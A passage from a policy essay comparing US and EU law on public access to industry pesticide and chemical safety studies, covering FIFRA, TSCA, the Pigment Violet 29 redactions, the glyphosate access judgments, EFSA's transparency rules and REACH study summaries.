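The rules were different for studies submitted from 1972 to 1978, when a company could mark material as a trade secret on submission. If EPA accepted the claim, the law barred the agency from publishing the material or using it for a rival without the company's consent. Monsanto was entitled to rely on that guarantee, so breaking it could amount to a taking. Even then, the company couldn't stop EPA from releasing the studies and could only sue the government for compensation afterwards.

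The Court also limited what a company could claim for. A company may have lost property if disclosure of its study helps competitors. But if customers stop buying a pesticide because a published study shows that it has harmful side effects, the company has lost sales, not a trade secret, and the government owes it nothing.

A legislature can therefore require disclosure of future studies, at least under the US Constitution, if it states the terms before companies submit them. The terms must be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. The justices thought disclosure served one, since it lets outsiders check EPA's decisions and lets people judge risks particular to their own use of a product. The government may have to pay companies more to open old files if an earlier law promised secrecy. The ruling also gives less support to a government that demands studies without offering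 anything in return, because the Court relied on Monsanto having received a registration in exchange.

### What world trade rules allow

Article 39.3 of the *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS, 1994) binds members of the World Trade Organization. It applies to undisclosed test data that took considerable effort to produce and that a government requires before approving a drug or agricultural chemical containing a new chemical entity. It covers data on a new weedkiller for wheat but not on an industrial solvent.

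Governments must protect such data against "unfair commercial use". They must also keep the data confidential, "except where necessary to protect the public" or unless they take steps to ensure that nobody makes unfair commercial use of the data.

Drug and pesticide companies that do original research generally take "unfair commercial use" to include a regulator's reliance on their data to approve a competitor's product. On that reading, governments must give them a period of exclusive use. Critics think the phrase covers only dishonest conduct, such as stealing a study or obtaining it by deception. On their reading, a regulator that consults an old study to assess a cheaper copy of a drug is acting neither unfairly nor commercially. According to *The 13th Round*, developing countries led by India opposed exclusive use during the negotiations, arguing that test data weren't intellectual property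 and that exclusive use would hurt their generic manufacturers and make medicines harder to get.

Both sides can find support in the wording. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) notes in its slides that the agreement doesn't define "unfair", "commercial" or "use", but that protection against unfair commercial use has to involve more than keeping the data secret, which helps the companies. The critics' best evidence is that Article 39.3 doesn't mention exclusive use or give a number of years, although FIFRA had done both since 1978. Some later trade agreements go further than Article 39.3, and *Data Exclusivities and the Limits to TRIPS Harmonization* (Yu, 2022) treats them separately as "TRIPS-plus" developments.

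This dispute is mostly about when cheaper copies can enter the market. Under either reading, a government that protects the data against unfair commercial use may publish them without showing that disclosure is necessary to protect the public. FIFRA's combination of public access and limits on competitors' reliance fits this exception well. The separate exception for protecting the public is a weaker basis for routine publication, because a company could argue that a warning on the label would have been enough.

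### Copies that travel abroad

The remaining objection is that EPA's rules bind only EPA. A rival could take a published American study to a country with no exclusive use or compensation and register the same chemical there. O'Connor noted in the Monsanto case that publishing a study can weaken its owner's position in foreign markets, while EPA's use of it to assess a rival's application does not. Article 39.3 may not help the owner much, because it protects only undisclosed data. The South Centre (2019), an organisation of developing countries, lists this as a separate condition in its study of the article. A foreign government could say that a study EPA has released no longer qualifies.

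How much the owner loses from disclosure depends on how the foreign regulator works. If the regulator approves a rival's copy of a chemical because the original company has already registered it there, or because EPA has approved it, the rival doesn't need the study, so keeping it secret in the US doesn't protect the owner. If applicants must prove that they own their data or have permission to use them, a rival with a copied report will have trouble doing so. The owner is most exposed in a country that requires full study reports but doesn't ask where they came from.

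The justices did not estimate the possible losses. They observed that a company could give up the American market if it valued secrecy more, and that Monsanto had instead expanded its research and continued to submit data after 1978. This is weak evidence that disclosure was tolerable, since Monsanto was fighting the rules in court and may have expected to win.

A government can reduce the risk that a competitor will use a released report to register its own product abroad. It can mark every page as a public copy, so that a foreign regulator can recognise it, or make readers promise not to use the report to register a product. Neither measure helps if the regulator doesn't care who owns the study. A toxicologist who posts the complete report online also makes it available to rivals, so the risk abroad is some reason to limit republication of whole reports, but a much weaker reason to stop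 the toxicologist from reading the report and publishing an analysis of it.

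## What the United States publishes about pesticides and industrial chemicals

Under American pesticide law, almost anyone outside the international pesticide trade can get the safety study report behind a registered pesticide on request, but the company may sue them if they post the whole report online. The law on industrial chemicals puts no conditions on readers. However, in the first risk evaluation that EPA drafted after Congress strengthened that law, the agency withheld all 24 of the companies' studies.

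### Which parts of a pesticide study are public

Section 10 of FIFRA forbids EPA to publish trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but Section 10(d)(1) exempts most safety studies from that ban. It makes available to the public all information on the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test on a registered or previously registered pesticide (OpenJurist, *7 U.S.C. § 136H*). EPA also applies the rule to efficacy studies, which test whether the product works.

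There are three exceptions. A company can keep these out of the released copy:

- manufacturing and quality control processes
- the details of methods for detecting or measuring an inert ingredient that the company added deliberately
- the identity of such an ingredient, or the percentage of it in the product

The company can't claim the doses, the tumour counts or the pathologist's remarks as confidential. EPA may release even the information covered by the exceptions if it determines that disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It must then give the company 30 days' notice, or at least ten if the danger to public health is imminent, and the company can use that time to ask a court to stop the release.

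The third exception can make a study harder for a toxicologist to interpret. Some inert ingredients are harmful to people, and if a laboratory tested the finished product, a reader may not be able to tell which inert ingredients the rats swallowed.

The words "registered or previously registered" also limit the rule. While EPA is still considering a new active ingredient, no product containing it is registered, so section 10(d)(1) doesn't yet give the public access to the studies. An outsider can demand the full rat study only after EPA has made the registration decision that the study was meant to inform.

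### One request, from study number to published analysis

Suppose a toxicologist at a Swedish university wants EPA's copy of a two-year rat study of a weedkiller. She first has to find the study's Master Record Identification (MRID) number, which EPA assigns and normally cites in its reviews.

She then requests the study under the Freedom of Information Act, the general US law on access to government records, which foreigners can also use. The agency has 20 working days to decide on a request, plus ten more in unusual circumstances. This deadline applies only to the decision, so the report may arrive much later.

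Before EPA gives her the study, the toxicologist must sign an affirmation. Section 10(g) forbids EPA to knowingly give a company's data to any business that makes, sells or distributes pesticides outside the United States, or to its staff or agents, unless the company that submitted the data consents. She affirms that she doesn't work for such a business, doesn't plan to deliver or sell the study to one, and won't let one obtain it from her, whether on purpose or through negligence. She can sign whatever her nationality, while even an American couldn't sign if he worked for Bayer. If she is requesting the study for someone else, she must name the client. A knowingly false statement is a crime. The form is still in force, and the EPA web page that carries it, *Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status*, dates from July 2026.

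EPA next removes the confidential parts. This should be simple for most studies, because the company had to put those parts in a separate attachment at the back of the report. If EPA wants to release something the company considers protected, it must notify the company by certified mail and wait 30 days, during which the company can go to court.

When EPA sends the toxicologist the study, it must record her name and organisation and pass both to the company. The company could not refuse her the study, but it now knows she has it and can prepare a reply. Some researchers may not like this, particularly if they depend on industry funding.

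She can safely publish her own analysis, but it is less clear how much of the report she can pass on. In its October 1984 *Explanation of the Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status*, EPA says that a person breaks the law by signing the form while intending to publish an unpublished toxicity study in full. EPA allows brief excerpts, summaries and critiques, since they would probably be no use for registering a product abroad. It also allows publication of the full report if the owner agrees or the report is already freely available.

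EPA has taken no position on what happens if she signs honestly and later decides to publish. Some companies argue "vigorously" that section 10(g) still binds her, and EPA warns that they may take her to court. The agency suggests she keep the data secure and consider getting legal advice before publishing them.

The advice does not settle what someone who redoes the statistics can publish. A good re-analysis would include the results for each animal so that others could check it, but those tables can run to hundreds of pages, which is too long for a brief excerpt. The law is meant to stop people from using a study to satisfy a foreign regulator, and the tables without the rest of the report would probably not be enough for that. A cautious researcher will publish the conclusions and the study number, and each reader who wants the data must then go through the same process to request it.

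Even under Section 10(g), representatives of multinational companies may see certain abstracted data, or view the full data without copying them, according to EPA's registration manual. This arrangement makes sense if the main danger is that someone will file a copy with a regulator abroad, although a chemist could still remember useful details.

### What EPA publishes without a request

Proactive disclosure means that a regulator publishes documents without anyone having to ask. Section 10(g) makes this hard for pesticide studies. If EPA put a full report on its website, any foreign manufacturer could download it, and the agency would have trouble claiming that it hadn't disclosed the report knowingly. An exception lets EPA disclose relevant information to anyone during public proceedings on whether a pesticide causes unreasonable harm. This might allow it to post the important studies when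 it is considering banning a product.

EPA can publish its own reviews of company studies more easily than the studies themselves. It determined in *Disclosure of Reviews of Pesticide Test Data* (1985) that certain staff reviews are not entitled to confidential treatment. A review usually describes the laboratory's methods, the main results and the reviewer's conclusions. EPA posts many of these reviews, along with its risk assessments.

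In an EPA review, the agency rather than the company summarizes the study. This has some value, because regulators had often interpreted the missing brain studies more severely than the laboratories did. But a reader can't tell from a review whether the reviewer overlooked something.

### The rule for industrial chemicals

Section 14 of TSCA, the industrial chemicals law, also protects confidential business information. But Section 14(b) excludes health and safety studies from that protection if the chemical is already on the market, or if the Act requires testing or advance notice to EPA for it. EPA must still withhold anything that reveals how a company makes or processes a chemical, or the proportions of the chemicals in a mixture. The rest of the study is supposed to be public.

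TSCA has no equivalent of section 10(g), so on paper the public has better access to a study of a paint pigment than to a study of a weedkiller that people eat traces of in bread. EPA can post a complete study report online, and anyone, including a multinational company, can read it without signing anything. Readers face no special limit on sharing it.

### Twenty-four studies of a violet pigment

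Pigment Violet 29 colours inks, paints, coatings and plastics. In December 2016, EPA chose it as one of the first ten chemicals to evaluate under the newly amended TSCA. The agency published its draft evaluation, the first of the ten, in November 2018 and proposed to find that the pigment posed no unreasonable risk.

The draft relied on 24 company studies, and EPA released none of them. Seventeen dealt with human health, three with environmental hazards and four with the pigment's physical properties and what happens to it in the environment. *The Trump EPA’s latest TSCA gift to the chemical industry is illegal* (Denison, 2018) quotes the agency's reason as "a claim of business confidentiality by the data owners". Richard Denison was a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American campaign group. In place of the studies, EPA linked to summaries that the companies had written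 when they registered the pigment in Europe, but four of the studies had no summary.

EPA gave the full reports to its outside peer reviewers after training them to handle confidential material. It planned to close one hour of their roughly 28-hour meeting to the public. Denison asked how that could work, since a reviewer might mention confidential information during the public hours, and wilful disclosure is a crime.

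In December 2018, about a month after publishing the draft, EPA asked the companies to justify their claims. EPA's *Summary of External Peer Review and Public Comments and Disposition* (2021) states that they dropped 15 of the 24 claims and narrowed the other nine. EPA released the results in March 2019 and approved all the remaining redactions. National Law Review's *EPA Releases 24 Study Reports Used to Develop Draft Risk Evaluation* (2019) says that EPA admitted in a memorandum that the claims over entire reports had been "erroneously" made. Because of the 15 dropped claims, the public had no access to those complete reports for four months.

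The nine included the most important study, a BASF test of whether the pigment harmed reproduction or the development of the young. EPA had used the result to calculate the margin of exposure for workers, which compares the dose that was harmless to animals with the dose that people receive. EPA withheld all but about 100 of the report's 430 pages, and EDF and 19 other groups complained about this in a letter, *Continued Withholding of Pigment Violet 29 Health and Safety Studies* (2019). The missing pages included the observations of each animal's reproduction and the pathology results.

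The groups also noticed that ten of the released "studies" consisted of a single ten-page document from BASF, shorter than the summaries already available in Europe. They argued that EPA either had never received the full reports or was still withholding them.

The European summaries were an unreliable substitute. EDF found that the companies' summaries had changed without notice or explanation and no longer matched the full reports. It suspected that somebody had deleted information because EDF had quoted it in its comments. EDF had no direct proof of this motive, but readers can't rule it out if they have only an editable summary.

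The peer reviewers compared the full reports with the public versions and agreed that the redactions did not materially affect the draft's description of the risk. They also found that the summary statistics in the BASF study were consistent with the data for the animals, according to TSCAblog's *EPA Publishes TSCA SACC Meeting Minutes and Final Report*. This is good evidence that the redacted pages weren't hiding a danger, because the reviewers had seen both versions and didn't work for the companies.

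The critics' case therefore rests more on other chemicals than on Pigment Violet 29. Former EPA employees wrote in the Environmental Protection Network's *Review of Recently released BASF Studies* (2019) that full disclosure might not change the finding on this pigment, but that confidential data could make a significant difference for other chemicals. They thought disclosure was especially important when EPA finds that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk. That seems right, because after such a finding, usually nobody has a reason to look at the data again.

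### Did section 14 apply?

The campaigners relied on two clauses of section 14(b)(2). Clause (A) removes protection from health and safety studies "submitted under this Act". EPA had requested the pigment studies for an evaluation under TSCA, and the companies knew this when they sent them, so the campaigners argued that the studies clearly qualified. Clause (B) removes protection from information "reported to, or otherwise obtained by," EPA from a health and safety study, so it shouldn't matter how EPA got the study.

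EPA rejected this, concluding that section 14 "did not govern these studies" and that the redacted material was entitled to confidential treatment under the agency's general rules. According to the letter from EDF and its allies, EPA explained that a foreign manufacturer had provided the information voluntarily.

The critics have the better reading of the text. EPA could make some case that a study sent as a favour was not "submitted under" the Act, but it could hardly deny that the study was "otherwise obtained by" the agency. It had the studies and was using them to decide whether a chemical on the American market was safe.

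Besides its legal problem, EPA risked losing evidence on chemical safety. In February 2019 a Swiss subsidiary of BASF wrote to the agency about a Freedom of Information Act request for the studies. The campaigners cite the letter as a warning that industry would stop sharing foreign studies unless EPA promised to keep them confidential. If companies did stop, EPA would have less evidence about many chemicals, because much of the testing is done for European regulators.

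EPA has other ways to get evidence. Section 4 of TSCA lets it order American manufacturers and importers to test a chemical, and the campaigners pointed out that EPA would have to publish the results. Denison recalled that a few years earlier the agency had considered subpoenaing studies that companies had already sent to Europe. But repeating an animal study takes time and kills more rats, and a subpoena may not work against a study's owner in Switzerland.

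EPA did use its power to order tests on Pigment Violet 29, but to measure how well the pigment dissolves and how much dust workers breathe, not to replace the redacted studies. In January 2021 it published a final evaluation that reversed the draft and found an unreasonable risk. The reversal suggests that the draft deserved more scrutiny than the public could give it, but it isn't evidence that the withheld pages would have changed anything, because EPA had better data on dust by then. More than five years after the final evaluation, EPA still had not issued the required final rule to control the risk, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

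### Confidentiality claims that run out

The 2016 amendments to TSCA, known as the Lautenberg Act, were meant to stop companies from marking documents confidential out of habit. When companies make a confidentiality claim, they must now usually explain how disclosure would harm them. EPA must review all claims to keep the names of chemicals on the market secret and at least a quarter of most other claims, normally within 90 days. Claims that EPA does not reject expire after ten years unless it extends them.

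Some information is exempt from both the review and the ten-year limit. According to EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration*, this includes manufacturing processes, sales information, supplier and customer names, the full composition of mixtures, specific uses and exact production volumes. The name of a new chemical is also exempt until the company offers the chemical for sale.

If a company submitted a document on 1 September 2016, its confidentiality claims expire on 1 September 2026. EPA must warn the company by 3 July. The company must ask for an extension by 2 August, and EPA should decide by 1 September. An extension lasts up to ten more years, and the law doesn't limit the number of extensions. If EPA refuses, it must give its reasons at least 30 days before releasing the information, which gives the company time to sue.

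Unlike other confidentiality claims, all claims for the same chemical name expire on a single date, ten years after the first claim that EPA approved, even if other companies made theirs later. Names matter because a toxicologist can't easily connect two safety studies if one gives only a vague generic name for the chemical.

Delay by the agency benefits the information's owner. EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026) commits the agency to withholding the information until it has given the required notice and finished any review. If EPA lacks the staff to do this, the information stays secret past the claim's expiry date.

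### What EPA did when the first claims expired

The first claims under the ten-year rule expired on 22 June 2026. EPA (2026) posted its first public list of expiring claims on 24 April, 59 days earlier. The law requires 60 days' notice, so notice for the earliest claims was a day late unless EPA had already written to those companies directly. EPA added the August claims to the list at the end of May. The law firm Steptoe reported in *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026) that the process would affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027, and that officials were "scrambling" to prepare the online system.

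Unlike in the first round, EPA has to review every extension request, but it is unclear how strict it will be. Companies can rely on the justification they gave ten years ago, except for the names of chemicals, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), the slides for a webinar in May. But Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) reports that officials warned at the webinar that a justification that was good enough originally might not be now. A strict review would make sense, since most commercial secrets lose value over a decade.

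By the middle of the year, confidentiality claims had begun to expire, and EPA was sending notices and posting new lists. Once a claim expires, EPA can release the information but doesn't have to post it, so someone may still need to know the document exists and ask for it.

The ten-year expiry rule may not apply to the Pigment Violet 29 redactions, because it is part of section 14 and EPA decided that section 14 didn't govern those studies. If it doesn't apply, the 330 or so missing pages of the BASF study can stay redacted indefinitely, which gives them more protection than a trade secret submitted in the ordinary way.

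Congress considered rewriting TSCA in 2026. A House draft would have made sweeping changes to many parts of the law, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA* (2026), while the Senate draft focused on the review of new chemicals. Neither has become law. In September, with elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments and extended only EPA's power to collect fees, until 11 December 2026, as National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reported. Section 14 has therefore not changed since 2016.

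### Where the owner has a veto

| Access that someone wants | Can the owner stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the public wants to read a study of a registered pesticide | No, apart from the three exceptions | FIFRA section 10(d)(1) |
| A multinational pesticide company wants a copy of that study | Yes, in law | FIFRA section 10(g) requires the owner's consent |
| A reader wants to post the whole pesticide study online | Yes, in law, if the reader intended this when signing; otherwise the owner can threaten to sue | EPA's reading of section 10(g); the later duties are unsettled |
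| A member of the public wants a study of a pesticide that never won registration | Usually, in practice | Section 10(d)(1) doesn't cover it, and EPA must protect it if it is confidential |
| A member of the public wants a study that a company submitted under TSCA on a chemical already on the market | No, apart from details of processes and mixtures | TSCA section 14(b) |
| A member of the public wants a foreign company's study that EPA obtained by asking | Yes, in practice | EPA's position on Pigment Violet 29 |

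Apart from the veto over rivals, which Congress deliberately wrote into the law, the last entry is the most troubling because it depends on a choice by EPA. The agency could drop its reading of section 14, or refuse to find a chemical safe based on a study it can't publish. It could also require companies to hand over the studies they have. A December 2024 rule does this for health and safety studies on certain chemicals, and EPA couldn't call those studies voluntary because companies would be legally required to submit them. But the agency has postponed the reporting until May 2027, and according to National Law Review, it will probably issue few new testing orders until it has reviewed those submissions.

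Owners can also delay disclosure by suing, even when they have no right to refuse it. In a case EDF brought in 2020, a federal judge ordered EPA to produce about 84 unredacted premanufacture notices, which companies file before they start making a new chemical. The court's protective order would have restricted who could see them. Ten days before the deadline in March 2026, the chemical company Arkema sued EPA to stop it from handing over Arkema's notices. EPA then missed the deadline and asked the judge to pause the whole order, according to Steptoe, so one company's objection also delayed the other companies' notices.

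## What the European Union publishes about pesticides and industrial chemicals

EFSA publishes the studies in pesticide applications filed since March 2021 before it evaluates them, with the confidential parts masked. The Swedish toxicologist who had to sign an affirmation to get a rat study from EPA may therefore be able to read the same study on a European website without requesting it. For studies in older applications, she usually has to file a request under a general law on access to documents, and the company can object. For most industrial chemicals, the European authorities never receive the full report, so they can publish only a summary.

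### Asking for a study

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents that EU institutions hold, and it also applies to EFSA and ECHA. A requester doesn't have to give a reason. The agency has 15 working days to answer, which it can extend once by another 15. If it refuses, the requester can file a confirmatory application, which obliges the agency to reconsider. After that, the requester can sue in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. In 2025 EFSA processed 312 requests on all subjects, the most in ten years, and registered nine confirmatory applications, according to its annual activity report (EFSA, 2026).

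Under Article 4(2), an institution must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, including its intellectual property, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The institution normally consults the company first. The company can't veto disclosure, but it has an advantage because it can describe its likely losses in detail, while the requester has to explain why the public needs a study she hasn't read. The EU courts have generally expected requesters to give a more specific reason than transparency.

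A second law, the Aarhus Regulation (1367/2006), can remove the need for that argument. Under it, an overriding public interest "shall be deemed to exist" if the information "relates to emissions into the environment". The institution then can't refuse on commercial grounds, however much the company might lose. People outside the EU can also use the access law to request environmental information.

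This helps the toxicologist only if a pesticide safety study relates to emissions. The courts took until 2019 to reach an answer fairly favourable to her, mostly in cases about glyphosate.

### What counts as an emission

In December 2010, Greenpeace Netherlands and PAN Europe asked the European Commission for the documents behind glyphosate's first EU approval. The Commission withheld one volume of the assessment report, which the German authorities had written and didn't want released. The volume described the impurities in different companies' glyphosate, the analyses of production batches and the composition of the products the companies had tested. The Commission argued that competitors could use this information to work out how the companies made glyphosate.

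The General Court ruled for the campaigners in October 2013. It held that the information only had to relate to emissions in a sufficiently direct manner. This information met that test because glyphosate's impurities also enter the environment when farmers spray it. The Commission appealed.

In November 2016 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set that judgment aside, but it didn't accept the Commission's argument either. The Commission wanted "emissions" to mean releases from industrial installations such as factories. The judges held that spraying a pesticide also counts, as long as the release is real or foreseeable under normal or realistic conditions of use. However, they found the General Court's test too loose. Nearly everything about a pesticide has some direct link to its release, so companies would have had almost no commercial protection left. They gave a narrower definition.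 Information relates to emissions if it covers:

- what is or foreseeably will be released, in what quantity, when and where
- the effects of those releases on the environment
- what the public needs to check whether the authority assessed the releases correctly

The Court of Justice decided *Bayer CropScience* on the same day. It was a Dutch case about imidacloprid, an insecticide that can harm bees. A foundation for the protection of bees had asked the Dutch pesticide authority for 84 documents. National authorities follow a separate directive on environmental information, which has a similar rule on emissions. The judges said the rule covers data on residues in the environment and measurements of spray drift, whether the data come from a field or a laboratory. It does not cover tests at doses far above the authorised maximum, because nobody should expect releases that large in practice.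 If a document contains both kinds of data and the authority can separate them, it only has to release the data on emissions.

The Greenpeace case then went back to the General Court, which applied the new definition in November 2018 and ruled against the campaigners. The EU approves active substances, but farmers spray finished products, which each member state authorises separately. Those products may have different ingredients and conditions of use from the ones in the EU file. The court therefore concluded that the withheld volume didn't describe foreseeable emissions. That conclusion is odd for a chemical that farmers had been spraying for decades, although the recipe of a tested product may not match what anyone sprays.

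In March 2019 the same court decided two cases about access to studies of glyphosate's health effects. Anthony Tweedale had asked EFSA for two toxicity studies that regulators had used to set the acceptable daily intake. Heidi Hautala and three other members of the European Parliament had asked for the methods, results and discussion sections of unpublished cancer studies. EFSA had released raw data and tables of findings but withheld other parts, partly because it thought outsiders didn't need them to check its assessment. It also denied that the studies related to emissions.

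The court annulled both refusals. Products containing glyphosate were already in use, and their residues were in plants, water and food, so the emissions weren't hypothetical. The public was entitled to know what was released and how it might affect them. The judges gave more weight to the purpose of the studies than to the laboratory conditions. Because the studies related to emissions, the companies' commercial interests couldn't justify withholding them.

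| Information | Does the emissions rule apply? |
|---|---|
| How much of a pesticide farmers release, where and when | Yes |
| Residues after use, and spray drift | Yes |
| Toxicity and cancer studies of a pesticide already in use | Yes, on the General Court's 2019 reading |
| Tests at doses far above the authorised maximum | No, according to the Court of Justice in *Bayer CropScience* |
| Impurities and product recipes in the EU approval file for glyphosate | No, according to the General Court in 2018 |

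The third and fourth entries are hard to reconcile. Laboratories give some of the rats in cancer studies far more of a pesticide than people get from food, since a test with a few hundred animals would otherwise miss a rare tumour. A company could argue that these are the unrealistic doses the Court of Justice excluded. I think the 2019 approach makes more sense. Regulators use the results at high doses to work out which low doses are safe, so nobody can check the safety limit without seeing both. But the 2019 judgments came from the lower court, and the Court of Justice could still read the rule more narrowly.

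The rule is also less useful before a new pesticide goes on sale. In 2019 the judges relied on glyphosate already being in use, so an agency could argue that emissions of an unapproved substance are still hypothetical. The requester would then have to argue that the public interest outweighs the company's losses, and by the time a court ruled, the substance might have been approved for years.

### How EFSA publishes an application

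The EU changed the rules in 2019, partly because of the campaign against glyphosate. More than a million people had signed a European citizens' initiative that objected, among other things, to secrecy around the industry's studies. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381*, often called the Transparency Regulation, cites the initiative and says that the public should have easy access to all the scientific data supporting an application, as early as possible in the assessment and without having to ask.

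A company applying in 2026 to renew the EU approval of a weedkiller files complete study reports. If it wants to keep part of a report confidential, it submits a full version for the authorities, a sanitised version for the public, and a justification for each confidentiality claim, according to EFSA's *Updates on confidentiality* (2025). Once the application is admissible, EFSA publishes the sanitised version on its public website, OpenEFSA.

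EFSA publishes a company's report without the parts the company claims are confidential, then has ten weeks to decide whether those claims are justified. The company therefore controls what readers see at first, but it can't keep the rest of the report offline while it argues over a few pages.

Soon after publication, EFSA asks the public whether other relevant studies exist. The toxicologist can compare the application with EPA's files, which is how Mie and Rudén found the nine missing brain studies, and report any omission before EFSA reaches a conclusion. In the United States, she would get a study of a new active ingredient too late for that.

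### What a company can keep confidential

EFSA accepts commercial claims only for items on a closed list. According to the preamble, a company has to demonstrate that disclosure could harm its commercial interests to a significant degree. The general list covers:

- the manufacturing process, except for information relevant to safety
- commercial links between the applicant and a producer or importer
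- sourcing, market shares and business strategy
- the quantities of each component in the product, except where they are relevant to safety

The pesticides regulation adds three items to the list of information a company can keep confidential: impurities in the active substance that have no toxicological or environmental relevance, the results of production batches, and the complete composition of a pesticide product. Separate privacy rules protect the names of people who tested the product on animals. As in the United States, a company can't use the list to hide the doses or tumour counts in a safety study.

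If EFSA intends to reject a confidentiality claim, it sends the company a draft decision, and the company has two weeks to comment. After the final decision, the company has another two weeks to ask EFSA to reconsider, and EFSA keeps the disputed passages masked in the meantime. The company can go to the General Court only after EFSA has reconsidered. According to EFSA's *Confidentiality and sanitisation*, EFSA unmasks and publishes the text if the rejection stands.

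A company that loses can also withdraw the application. EFSA then stops its assessment and does not publish any information that the company had asked it to keep confidential. Information outside that request isn't protected. Withdrawing probably makes sense only when the secret is worth more to the company than the European market for the product.

The member state leading the assessment of a new active substance decides what stays confidential, after consulting EFSA. EFSA makes that decision itself for renewals. The standards applied to new substances could therefore differ somewhat between countries, although EFSA has written guidelines for national officials and set up a shared folder where it can comment on their drafts.

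EFSA can release information despite a valid confidentiality claim in two cases. It may do so if urgent action is essential to protect health or the environment. It must do so if the information forms part of its scientific conclusions and relates to foreseeable effects on people, animals or the environment. If EFSA concluded that an impurity in the weedkiller damaged the liver, for example, the company couldn't keep that finding secret, even though impurities are on the list. EFSA can reopen earlier confidentiality decisions to release such findings.

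### Objections from industry and campaigners

Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, thought the Commission's original proposal would make confidentiality almost impossible to obtain. The proposal required a company to give a "verifiable justification" that disclosure would significantly harm its interests. Cefic's *Transparency and sustainability of the EU risk assessment model* (2018) objected that no one can verify a harm that hasn't happened and won't happen while the information stays secret.

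Cefic's objection to the wording is reasonable, but a company can explain how a rival would use a production method, and an official can judge whether the explanation is plausible. The final law also requires the company to show only potential harm, which addresses much of the objection.

Other critics thought the same proposal would reduce access. The Greens/EFA, a political group in the European Parliament, warned in an analysis that the new confidentiality rules would partly replace the general access laws with more restrictive ones. A court might then have treated an item on the closed list as secret even if it related to emissions. The final law avoids this by stating that Regulation 1049/2001 and the Aarhus Regulation still apply. If EFSA masks part of a study, the toxicologist can still request that part and rely on the 2019 judgments.

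*Transparency of Food Risk Affairs* (2022), by the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe, said that the confidentiality rules still prevented sufficient transparency, and questioned the independence of studies that applicants produce and pay for. Publishing these studies lets outsiders look for bad design or biased interpretation, but the company still chooses the laboratory.

### What readers may do, and what remains unpublished

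Anyone can read the studies on OpenEFSA, including a competitor's staff, whereas the United States bans giving studies to multinational pesticide companies. The EU instead restricts how readers can use them. Publication doesn't give anyone permission to infringe copyright or to rely on a study in breach of its data protection period, and EFSA is legally required to obtain an undertaking from readers to respect these limits before giving them access. A reader can criticise a study and redo its statistics, but copying the whole report to another website could infringe the owner's copyright.

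This may also loosen the American rules in practice. If a company files the same study with both agencies, a researcher can get it from EFSA without signing EPA's affirmation, although she must still respect copyright.

The 2019 law has two large gaps. First, it doesn't apply to applications filed before 27 March 2021, so EFSA will publish many old studies only when companies resubmit them to renew an approval. Until then, readers have to request them. Second, the law mainly covers active substances. Member states authorise the finished products, and studies that a company sends only to a national authority don't automatically appear on OpenEFSA. A toxicologist who wants to know how a weedkiller's other ingredients affect its toxicity may have to ask several governments for the studies.

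### How the system is working

EFSA issued 518 confidentiality decisions in 2025, about as many as in 2024, across pesticides and the other products it assesses. It says the process stabilised after it reorganised the work in 2023 and added staff. The total does not show how often EFSA granted companies' confidentiality requests. When EFSA withholds all or part of a document that someone has requested, it most often does so to protect personal data, and next most often to protect commercial interests.

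The Commission had until 28 March 2026 to evaluate EFSA's performance from 2017 to 2024, according to *Information on Commission's evaluation of EFSA's performance (2017-2024)* (2024) from DG SANTE, its health department. The public consultation received 188 responses, including 59 from industry and 48 from public authorities, according to Food Safety News' *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey* (2025). Most respondents worked with EFSA directly, typically as applicants or as officials who use its advice. They are well placed to judge how much work the rules create, but less so to judge whether an outsider can understand a published study.

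FEFANA, which represents makers of speciality feed ingredients, said in its *Open industry letter on better EFSA performance* (2025) that confidentiality assessments and study notification had added to the administrative work, especially for smaller companies. It linked this extra work to long assessments.

The rules create more work, but EFSA's figures suggest that they aren't the main reason pesticide assessments run late. In 2025, EFSA adopted 69% of its pesticide assessments on time, compared with 92% for other applications, such as those for food enzymes and feed additives. Those applications also go through confidentiality checks. EFSA attributes the delays to pauses while it waits for missing information, and to a shortage of pesticide assessors at EFSA and in the member states.

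EFSA (2026) expected the evaluation to help it refine its strategy. In EFSA's own 2025 survey of more than 1,000 people who deal with it, 65% were satisfied with their access to its public data and how well they could use them, below its target of 75%. This is a rough measure of how useful they find the data.

### Industrial chemicals: the summary without the report

REACH, the main EU law on industrial chemicals (Regulation 1907/2006), requires a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration contains study summaries, but the full reports normally stay with their owners.

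REACH requires a "robust study summary" for the more important studies. This should describe the objectives, methods, results and conclusions in enough detail for someone to assess the study independently, "minimising the need to consult the full study report". For a rat study of a solvent, the summary would normally give the strain, number of animals, doses and main effects in each group, but not the results for each rat or the pathologist's notes.

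ECHA must publish the result of each toxicological and ecotoxicological study free online. It also publishes the study summaries, unless the company convinces the agency that publication could harm its own or another party's commercial interests. This gives the public some information about thousands of chemicals, including many that no government has evaluated in depth.

However, the company or a consultant it pays usually writes the summary, and readers can't check the summary against the report. The unreliable summaries in the Pigment Violet 29 case came from a REACH registration.

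ECHA can demand a full report if it has doubts about a summary. The public can't, because Regulation 1049/2001 covers only documents that an institution already holds, and even the rule on emissions doesn't help if ECHA never received the report. Unlike the owner of a weedkiller study filed at EFSA, the owner of a study of a widely used solvent can therefore veto public access to the full report in practice, although no law gives it that power.

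ECHA could ask for the full reports of only the studies that determine a safety limit or support a finding of low risk, which would let readers examine the evidence that matters most. People usually defend the current arrangement by pointing to its scale. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, and ECHA's staff couldn't read every report. Collecting them all would also mean checking claims about what is confidential, and EFSA already issues about 500 confidentiality decisions a year for a much smaller set of products. If ECHA asked only for the key studies, it would have far fewer claims to check.

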